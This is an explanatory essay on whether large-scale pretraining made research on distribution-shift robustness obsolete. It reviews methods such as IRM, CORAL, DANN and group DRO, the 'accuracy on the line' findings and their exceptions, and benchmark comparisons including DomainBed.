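# Whether large-scale pretraining made research on distribution-shift robustness obsolete

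## What did research on distribution shift set out to do?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. Models usually lose accuracy when the two differ, and through the 2010s researchers, many of them in computer vision, designed training methods to limit that loss. From 2021 on, models trained on hundreds of millions of web images handled many such shifts better, even though they used none of those methods. Whether this made the earlier research obsolete matters to people who work on AI safety, because they too have to guess which of today's problems will go away as models grow.

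Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) gave a medical example of the problem in *WILDS*. They trained a network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes by classifying small patches of microscope slides as tumour or normal. The network was right on 93.2% of new patches from the hospitals that had supplied the training slides, but on only 70.3% of patches from a hospital it had never seen. Tumour and normal patches were equally common, so random guessing would have scored 50%, and the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when it was tested on the new hospital.

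The drop in accuracy at the new hospital is probably due to differences in staining. Laboratories stain tissue to make the cells visible, but their methods differ, and earlier work on similar slides, cited by Koh and colleagues, suggests that staining is the main difference between hospitals. However, the two scores come from different slides, and the new hospital's slides may simply have been harder to classify. On several of their other datasets, Koh and colleagues could check for this by adding some data from the new source to the training set. Accuracy on the new source then rose, so the material was learnable and the shift had caused the lower accuracy.

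### Terms

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the task's training data, like the fresh patches from the familiar hospitals. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness, for instance by adding noise. So much early work used synthetic shifts because they are easy to make and define.

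Many failures under distribution shift result from spurious correlations, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by classifying the images by landscape, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

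More data of the same kind does not cure this. Arjovsky and colleagues make the point with a small calculation, in which a cause $X_1$ produces an outcome $Y$, and the outcome produces a symptom $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

Least-squares regression of $Y$ on both variables gives the cause a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and the symptom a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91. This is the right fit for these data, because the symptom predicts $Y$ better than the cause does. But if something else starts to drive the symptom, the prediction error can grow without limit. A regression on the cause alone fits the training data less well, but this change doesn't affect its error. Comparing datasets can help show which relationship is stable. In a second dataset with $\sigma^2 = 20$, the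 weight on the symptom rises to 0.95, while a regression on the cause alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both datasets. Researchers normally lose this information because they shuffle data from different sources together before training.

Pretraining means training a model on broad data first, and fine-tuning means training it further on one task's data. In zero-shot use, the model does a task without any training on that task's data. All three predate CLIP, the 2021 OpenAI model at the centre of the later argument. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016), for example, proposed a robustness method for recognising office objects that fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. CLIP learned from a larger and more varied dataset, with 400 million image-text pairs compared with about 1.3 million images in ImageNet's usual training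 set.

### How the robustness methods work

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average error over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error on one example. A robustness method changes either this objective or the examples that go into it. Several methods need to know each example's domain, which is its source, such as a particular hospital or camera.

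One family of methods trains a network so that its features have similar distributions in every domain. Sun and Saenko's Deep CORAL computes the covariance matrix of the features in the training domain, $C_S$, and in the target domain, $C_T$, and adds the penalty $\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_S - C_T\rVert_F^2$ to the training error, where $d$ is the number of features. This requires images from the target domain but no labels for them. In their own test, over six shifts between product photographs, webcam pictures and pictures from a better camera, average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.1%. The method is still in use, for example as one of the techniques in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026).

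Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) pursue the same goal with a second classifier. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train this classifier to predict which domain an input came from, while training the features to make its predictions worse. They do this with a layer that leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues justifies the method. Leaving aside terms for sample size, it bounds the error in the target domain by the sum of the error in the training domain, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the domains apart, and the error of the best single classifier for both. DANN is designed to reduce the first two quantities but does not control the third.

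If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, features that track tumours ought to be distributed differently there, and forcing the distributions to match across hospitals destroys information. Arjovsky and colleagues raised this objection in general form. Their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), instead looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every training domain. In the practical version, the penalty is the squared gradient of each domain's error with respect to a scaling factor on the model's output. It falls to zero when a slight rescaling would not reduce the error in any domain. A landscape feature that predicts cows 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another should fail this test, and the shape of the animal should pass.

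Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error, without constraining the features. Its objective is $\min_f \max_g R_g(f)$, where $R_g$ is the average error in group $g$, so training gives more weight to whichever group is doing badly. A dataset of online comments used by Koh and colleagues shows why this is needed. An ordinary classifier for toxic comments scored 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the combination of label and demographic group where it did worst, because it had learned to associate mentions of some groups with toxicity.

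Data augmentation is an older and cruder method. It randomly alters the training images but keeps their labels, so the network learns to ignore the alterations. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) cropped and flipped images, shifted their colours and turned one in ten grey. They note that augmentation helps most when the alterations resemble the real differences between domains. Random colour changes, for example, could plausibly mimic differences in stain.

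Adversarial training replaces random alterations of the training images with the most harmful ones. For each image, an algorithm searches for the tiny change in pixel values that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the changed image with its correct label. Despite the similar name, the method has little to do with domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN). It aims for adversarial robustness, meaning correct behaviour on inputs that someone has chosen to make the model fail. Researchers also hoped it would help with shifts nobody had designed.

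### The test sets

Researchers need unfamiliar data to test methods designed to handle it, and the most instructive test set came from an attempt to avoid any shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) suspected that years of competition on one fixed set of test images might have tuned models to those images, so they built a new test set by following the original process. They collected images from a similar period on Flickr, the photo site used for the original, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels under the original instructions. They then drew 10,000 images from those that passed.

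Every model was less accurate on the new test images. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. VGG-19 fell from 74.2% to 61.9%, and ResNet-152, a later and widely used design, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. Accuracy typically fell by about 12 points, which Recht and colleagues equated to roughly five years of progress.

The drop in accuracy is too large to be chance, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. If tuning to the old test images had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the old ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder and that the models were sensitive to small details of how people select pictures. By keeping only the easiest candidate images, they could restore the original scores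 almost exactly. In a later experiment that Taori and colleagues cite, people did about equally well on both sets.

The new set became known as ImageNet-V2. Together with seven others it supplies most of the evidence in the later dispute.

| Test set | What it contains | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new photographs, selected by ImageNet's original procedure | Natural |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a wide variety of scenes; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's | Natural |
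| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes | Natural |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 ImageNet classes | Natural |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs of 200 classes, kept because a ResNet-50 network got them wrong | Natural |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test images with noise, blur, simulated weather or compression damage | Synthetic |
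| DomainNet | 345 classes in six styles, from photographs to clip art and quick drawings | Natural |
| WILDS | Ten datasets from applications, among them tumour slides, wildlife cameras, satellite images and product reviews | Natural |

The category of "natural" shifts is broad enough to include a sketch of a dog, because the image is unmodified, but few deployed systems fail because of sketches. Koh and colleagues built WILDS because they thought the field's usual datasets didn't adequately represent data from hospitals, cameras and satellites.

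### Why it counted as a safety problem

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wanted AI safety problems that people could run experiments on immediately, at a time when much public discussion of AI accidents concerned hypothetical superintelligent machines. Distributional shift was one of the five problems they chose in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their running example is a cleaning robot that learned to clean factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

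Amodei and colleagues worried about overconfidence as well as poor accuracy. A model outside its training distribution often reports high confidence in its wrong answers, and some of them had seen this in speech recognisers trained on clean recordings and then given noisy ones. If a medical model is confident in a wrong diagnosis, the case may never be flagged for a doctor who could catch the error. An agent controlling a power grid could overload it after wrongly detecting an electricity shortage in one region. Safety checks that rely on a trained model can also fail without warning. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a model to often perform well on the new distribution and to detect when it is performing badly. Researchers commonly use most of the test sets above to measure only accuracy.

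Other safety researchers took up the problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes distributional shift among its problems. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded much AI safety research, helped pay for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), which brought group DRO to deep networks.

*Concrete Problems* also describes, in a single paragraph, training on many distributions at once in the hope that a model that does well on all of them will do well on a new one. This approach later overtook the others, and one of the paper's authors had already seen it succeed in speech recognition. The paper adds that such a model would need rigorous testing on data very unlike its training data, and that it should still be able to recognise inputs too unfamiliar for it to handle.

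### What "obsolete" could mean

By 2020, both Taori and colleagues and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reported little or no gain from most methods designed to improve robustness to distribution shift. CLIP's robustness a year later made these methods look even less useful. Saying that large-scale pretraining made this research obsolete can mean that the methods were outperformed, that the problem was solved, or that the work was wasted, and evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

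The easiest question to settle is whether the methods were outperformed. Researchers can compare out-of-distribution accuracy with and without the methods under equal conditions, then check the accuracy that broader training data achieves.

To solve the problem, a pretrained model would have to stay accurate at the new hospital and, by the standard of *Concrete Problems*, also detect when its accuracy had dropped. A method can be outperformed in every comparison even though the failure it was meant to prevent still occurs.

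Whether research on distribution shift was wasted depends on what else it produced. Even the failure of its methods counts against dismissing the field, because researchers within the field exposed their weakness. OpenAI also used the distribution-shift test sets ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A to show that CLIP was robust.

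## What does "accuracy on the line" show?

A fair test of a robustness method compares it with what ordinary training would have achieved, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy alone does not show this. Taori and colleagues explain why with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model has higher OOD accuracy, even though it lost 14 points to the shift and the first lost only 5. Because the second model is better at the task in general, its OOD accuracy hides how badly it copes with the shift.

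The size of the drop is not a good measure either, because a model that guesses at random loses nothing under most shifts. Taori and colleagues instead compare each model with ordinary models of the same ID accuracy. They fitted a curve, $\beta$, to the scores of 78 ImageNet models that used no robustness method, so $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy to expect from a model with ID accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's actual OOD accuracy and this expected value:

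$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. An ordinary model has a $\rho$ of about zero.

A method can raise $\rho$ and still make a model worse, if it lowers both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy when a method turns model $f$ into model $f'$:

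$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful method needs both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. Adversarial training did not meet this requirement on a set of nearly identical video frames, where ResNet-50 networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

Effective robustness only makes sense if ordinary models with the same ID accuracy also have about the same OOD accuracy, because that OOD accuracy is the baseline for measuring it.

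### How closely models follow the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such baselines using more than 3,000 trained models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. For each shift, they trained many models on the same source of data, measured each one's accuracy on ID and OOD data, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

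"Accuracy on the Line" rescales both axes with the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, so the distance from 98% to 99% is about eleven times the distance from 50% to 51%. Taori and colleagues had used the similar logit transform, $\log(p/(1-p))$. With either transform, the points fall much closer to a straight line than they do with raw percentages.

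| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built like the original | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images, 2002–2013) | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
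| YCB-Objects (rendered household objects) | The same objects with altered lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife cameras) | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 pretrained, 0.536 from scratch | 66 and 63 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for. The fits in the table are extremely tight for data of this kind, except for the wildlife cameras. The pattern also holds for satellite images, so it is not confined to copies of academic test sets.

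Existing theory had not predicted this. The bounds used to justify methods such as DANN make OOD accuracy predictable from in-distribution accuracy only when the two distributions are close, in which case the two accuracies must be nearly equal. In these experiments the accuracies were often far apart, yet in-distribution accuracy still predicted OOD accuracy almost perfectly.

Miller and colleagues then tried to move models off the line. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 they varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of it. $R^2$ was 0.99 in each case. A network trained on little data does badly on both test sets, but its accuracy on the shifted one is still about what its ID accuracy predicts. They found the same on four other shifts, including the satellite images.

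In these experiments, scaling up parameters, training time or data from the same source raised OOD accuracy but not effective robustness.

### A simple model that produces a line

Miller and colleagues also constructed a setting in which the line follows from the mathematics. There are two equally common classes, $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, and each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers scattered around the centre of its class:

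$$x \mid y \sim N(\mu y,\; \sigma^2 I)$$

The shift rescales the class centres by $\alpha$, moves them a distance $\kappa$ in a random direction $\Delta$ of length 1, and multiplies the scatter by $\gamma$:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \kappa\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

(Miller and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\kappa$, but that letter already stands for the baseline here.) A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. It is right whenever $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive, and on the original data this quantity is normally distributed with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$. Its rescaled ID accuracy is therefore

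$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) = \frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Substituting the shifted centre and scatter gives the rescaled OOD accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{\kappa}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and the second is the deviation from it. If the classifier's weights do not depend on the direction of the shift, $\theta$ and $\Delta$ are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, and the deviation is small. Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues makes this exact. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

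$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)\right| \le \frac{\kappa}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, $\gamma = \sigma = 1$ and a probability of 95%, the deviation in 100,000 dimensions is at most 0.004 on the probit scale, which is less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. In 100 dimensions it could be about 5 points. The training method drops out because the weights affect the first term only through ID accuracy. Real images are not Gaussian and deep networks are not linear, so this is only a candidate explanation. In a simulation, though, nearest-neighbour and random-feature classifiers followed the same line, even though the theorem does not cover them.

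Suppose the slope is 0.7 and the line has no offset. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which corresponds to a predicted OOD accuracy of 81.5%. If a model with 90% ID accuracy instead reaches 86% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is 4.5 points. A model on the line would need an ID accuracy of about 93.9% to reach 86%.

On the same line, the baseline for a model with 80% ID accuracy is 72.2%, so the hypothetical model that scored 75% is 2.8 points above the line. The hypothetical model that fell from 90% to 76% is 5.5 points below it.

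Miller and colleagues point out an easy way to get a model above the line, which shows why relative robustness is also needed. If an ordinary model has accuracies of 90% and 81.5% on a two-class task, replacing half of its answers with coin flips lowers them to 70% and 65.8%. The baseline for 70% is 64.3%, so the damaged model has an effective robustness of about 1.4 points, but its relative robustness is −15.8 points.

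### Where the line breaks

The line may fail when any assumption of the Gaussian model is violated, and some of these failures occur in real experiments. If an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the direction of the shift, $\theta$ and $\Delta$ are no longer nearly perpendicular, and the deviation from the line does not shrink in high dimensions. This fits earlier findings that ordinary networks have little or no accuracy on adversarial inputs, however high their ID accuracy, while several special methods achieve some.

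Plain Gaussian noise also breaks the line, which is odd for such a simple change. When Miller and colleagues added it to CIFAR-10 test images, $R^2$ was only 0.44. Their theory accounts for this. Suppose the scatter of the original data differs between directions, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the noise adds the same variance $s^2$ in every direction. The rescaled OOD accuracy is then

$$\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta + s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}}$$

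ID accuracy determines the ratio of $\theta^\top\mu$ to $\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}$ but not the extra term from the noise. If two classifiers are equally accurate on clean images but one relies on directions in which the data hardly vary, the noise lowers that one's accuracy more. Noise with the same covariance as the data shrinks the ratio by the same factor for every classifier, so the linear trend should return. When Miller and colleagues tried this, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

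Pretraining can raise accuracy under distribution shift above what the line predicts, because broad data may contain information about the shift. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the ordinary line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, but followed a different line for the wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with cameras in new places but help little with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

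The most troubling exception is Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tumour slides. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it. A hospital could not use ID accuracy to choose between these models. Effective robustness also has no clear meaning here, because the results do not form a line from which to measure it.

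Miller and colleagues did not establish the cause. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide resemble each other, so the test set has fewer independent examples than patches. When they simulated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few images, OOD accuracy became much more variable.

### When better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy

A spurious correlation should be able to make the line slope downward. If landscape helps identify cows in the training data but is misleading in the new data, a network that relies on it more should score higher on the training data and lower on the new data. The early studies found no case of this, and some researchers took that as a sign that real shifts are mild.

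Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such cases by looking more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained on it, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten random seeds for between one and ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, although the ID scores differed so little that the pattern was sometimes hard to see. The decline became obvious when they trained 24,000 more classifiers with a penalty that pushes them to rely on different features, because these covered a wider range of scores. In some of the plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

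They argue that earlier studies missed this because of the models those studies sampled. When they plotted only the tenth-epoch classifiers from all ten networks together, the decline disappeared and left a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. Florian Wenzel and colleagues had reported that pattern in a large study the same year and seen no trade-off.

Retraining a last layer with a special penalty differs from normal practice, but Teney and colleagues also trained standard networks on five other datasets and found inverse correlations, of varying strength, on four. One was Waterbirds, which pairs most waterbirds with water backgrounds and most landbirds with land. They admit they can't estimate how common the problem is.

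This result reveals a problem with comparisons of robustness methods, which commonly choose each method's settings by ID accuracy. A method that gives up some ID accuracy to gain OOD accuracy can't win under that rule, because researchers discard its best OOD models before the comparison. A finding that no method beats ordinary training is weaker if the researchers selected models this way.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, deliberately reversed the positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy and identified two conditions behind the reversal, wrong labels that the model memorises and features that are irrelevant or spurious. They used satellite images with an artificial correlation between region and label, gave the training images wrong labels with a probability of 0.5, and fine-tuned more than 400 models. Among models that fitted the noisy training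 set perfectly, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, despite the spurious feature. It was also positive, but weaker, when the models did not fully memorise the noisy labels, for instance because training had stopped early.

This probably happens because a model can fit a wrongly labelled image only by using details irrelevant to the task. Those details do little harm on familiar data, but the errors add up when the shift changes many of them at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, a shift that works against the classifier's weights flips a correct answer with probability at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$ if the classifier's confidence in that answer was not too high. The quantity $\Gamma$ grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses.

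In the linear simulation, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy, but with noisy labels they lowered OOD accuracy, because a larger set with the same noise rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, and the experiment shows only that the line can reverse under these conditions. However, web data also have noisy labels and many spurious features, so this kind of condition is not unusual.

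### What the average can hide

The straight lines could mean either that spurious correlations rarely do much harm or that the test sets lack the shifts that would expose them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line, so they consider these datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a Stanford HAI article about the work, Salaudeen criticised a tendency in the field to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

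This argument leaves open whether the old test sets are useless or just too coarse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched those test sets for examples on which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. Their procedure, OODSelect, records which of several hundred to several thousand models classify each OOD example correctly. It then gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, selecting examples that make the correlation between the models' ID and OOD accuracy as negative as it can.

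The largest such subset, relative to the size of its test set, came from chest X-rays. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images from an unfamiliar hospital system, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 of them (77%). Reversed subsets (with a correlation of −0.3 or lower) made up roughly a quarter of the images from one Camelyon17 hospital, 40% of those from another, and about half of a dataset of online comments. They made up only 6% of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

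A search designed to find negative correlations will find some by chance, so the researchers selected examples with one group of models and measured the correlation on other models. It was still negative, though weaker when the two groups used entirely different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the search was not simply picking out hard or mislabelled images.

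It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a "Pleural Other" finding, compared with 61% of all patients in the test set. That difference is real but too small to characterize the group. The correlation of −0.60 measures how consistently accuracy on the subset falls as ID accuracy rises, but not how far it falls. Since the full set still shows a strong positive correlation, the better models must gain more on the remaining 23% of images than they lose on the subset. A hospital that picks the model with the best ID accuracy would therefore probably get fewer errors overall, but it might get more of them on a large group of patients it can't easily identify.

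The reversal did not appear when Salaudeen and colleagues tested pretrained vision-language models zero-shot. Accuracy on the selected examples still rose with ID accuracy, with correlations of 0.62 or more. They warn against interpreting this as robustness. Either both sets were unfamiliar to the models, in the sense that the models had not trained specifically on them, or both were in the pretraining data because they are public.

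### Should researchers work only on ID accuracy?

Miller and colleagues were often asked whether the line makes separate research on robustness unnecessary, and they answer in their paper that it does not. If the line held everywhere, there would be little reason for such research, since every improvement in ordinary accuracy would carry over at a known rate. But some shifts do not follow a line. Where a line does exist, nobody had yet shown whether new robustness methods could rise above it. Pretraining already looked like a promising way to do so, and they gave CLIP as an example.

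The later work mostly strengthens the first of these reasons. It also counts against the same paper's advice that, where the line holds, practitioners can choose the model with the best in-distribution accuracy. Teney and colleagues object that a rising line can become a falling one as training continues, so a few points on a plot are not enough to justify choosing a model this way.

Miller and colleagues' methodological advice has held up better. They recommend that people who propose robustness methods report ID and OOD accuracy together, on a plot that includes ordinary models, and show that their method is above the line.

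## Did specialised robustness methods beat ordinary training?

Taori and colleagues had already compared robustness methods with ordinary training on ImageNet, using the kind of plot that Miller and colleagues recommend. Their 204 models included 78 ordinary ones that set the baseline, 86 that used a robustness method (adversarial training, special data augmentation or a modified architecture), and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set. They tested the models under 213 conditions, including adversarial attacks, 38 kinds of image corruption and seven natural shifts.

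### Synthetic gains rarely carried over

Many of the methods worked on synthetic shifts, with several models well above the baseline on corrupted images or under adversarial attack. But these gains were a poor predictor of how the models would handle new photographs. Among models not produced by ordinary training, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

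Averaging over many corruptions might have hidden a few useful ones, so Taori and colleagues also checked each one separately. Robustness to brightness changes and to Gaussian blur correlated with robustness to natural shifts somewhat more strongly than the rest did. However, models trained on brightened or blurred images did not gain substantial effective robustness on new datasets with natural shifts.

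Adversarial training only partly succeeded on the nearly identical video frames, because it raised effective but not relative robustness. The test uses one frame from a clip as the standard image, then takes the model's worst answer among the neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models showed the same pattern on a second video dataset, with 4.9 points of effective robustness on average and −0.7 of relative robustness for ResNet-50 networks.

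Suppose an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 55% on the worst frames of the first dataset. With the average relative robustness of −8.5, its adversarially trained counterpart would score 46.5%. With the average effective robustness of 6.7, other models that match the counterpart on the standard frames would score 39.8% on the worst ones. So adversarial training made predictions steadier than expected at that level of accuracy, but it lowered accuracy so much that the ordinary network was still the better choice.

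Specialised methods succeeded more clearly on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions. One adversarially trained network with added denoising layers passed both tests, with 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 of relative robustness. A combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gained 11.2 points of effective robustness. Heavy distortion of the training images may be more like the difference between a photograph and a painting than the difference between two collections of photographs. The best model trained on extra data still did better, with 29.1 points.

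Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50 (76%), the main exceptions on shifts between photograph collections had all trained on extra data. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had 2.1 points of effective robustness, several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5, and one trained with 300 million images from a Google collection had 1.1. That last model still lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, where the baseline predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23, so training on a large dataset did not guarantee even a small gain.

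Taori and colleagues also shrank ImageNet to as little as one thirty-second of the images per class, or to 125 of the 1,000 classes. This changed accuracy but not effective robustness. They suggested that the diversity or quality of labels might explain why only some large datasets helped.

None of this tested IRM, CORAL, DANN or group DRO. These methods need training data divided into domains or groups, and Taori and colleagues knew of no existing ImageNet models trained with DRO.

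### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite for methods that train on several domains and then face a new one. Earlier results were hard to compare because each paper used its own datasets, networks and tuning. For every method, DomainBed fine-tunes the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, with the same data augmentation on five collections of real images, and uses a smaller network on two collections of altered handwritten digits. It holds out each domain in turn as the unseen one. It tries 20 random choices of hyperparameters for each method. These are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks for the first version in 2020.

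Someone then has to pick one of the 20 results, and in this setting that is a serious problem. In ordinary machine learning, researchers pick the model that does best on held-out data resembling the test data. Here the test domain is supposed to be unknown. Many earlier papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so some may have used the test data. DomainBed compares three rules:

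- Choose the model with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, choose the settings that do best on the missing domain, and retrain on all of them.
- Choose by accuracy on images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle rule and do not consider it a valid benchmark, but it indicates how much better selection could help.

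The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets. It adds four methods to those introduced earlier. MMD matches feature distributions using a different distance from CORAL's. C-DANN applies DANN within each class. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG applies meta-learning to the training domains.

| Method | Held-out images | Left-out domain | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
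| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beats ordinary training by as much as one point under any rule. The choice of rule matters more than the choice of method. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four locations, switching from held-out images to the oracle raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 47.2% to 52.7%, far more than any method gained over it there.

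Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shows how the rule for choosing between models can decide the result. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. Arjovsky and colleagues, who designed it to test IRM, deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits so that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in a second and 10% in a third. A network trained on the first two domains is most accurate there if it follows colour, but it then gets only about 10% right in the third. Choosing models by their accuracy on held-out images from the training domains favours this behaviour, so a version of IRM that ignored colour would score lower and be rejected.

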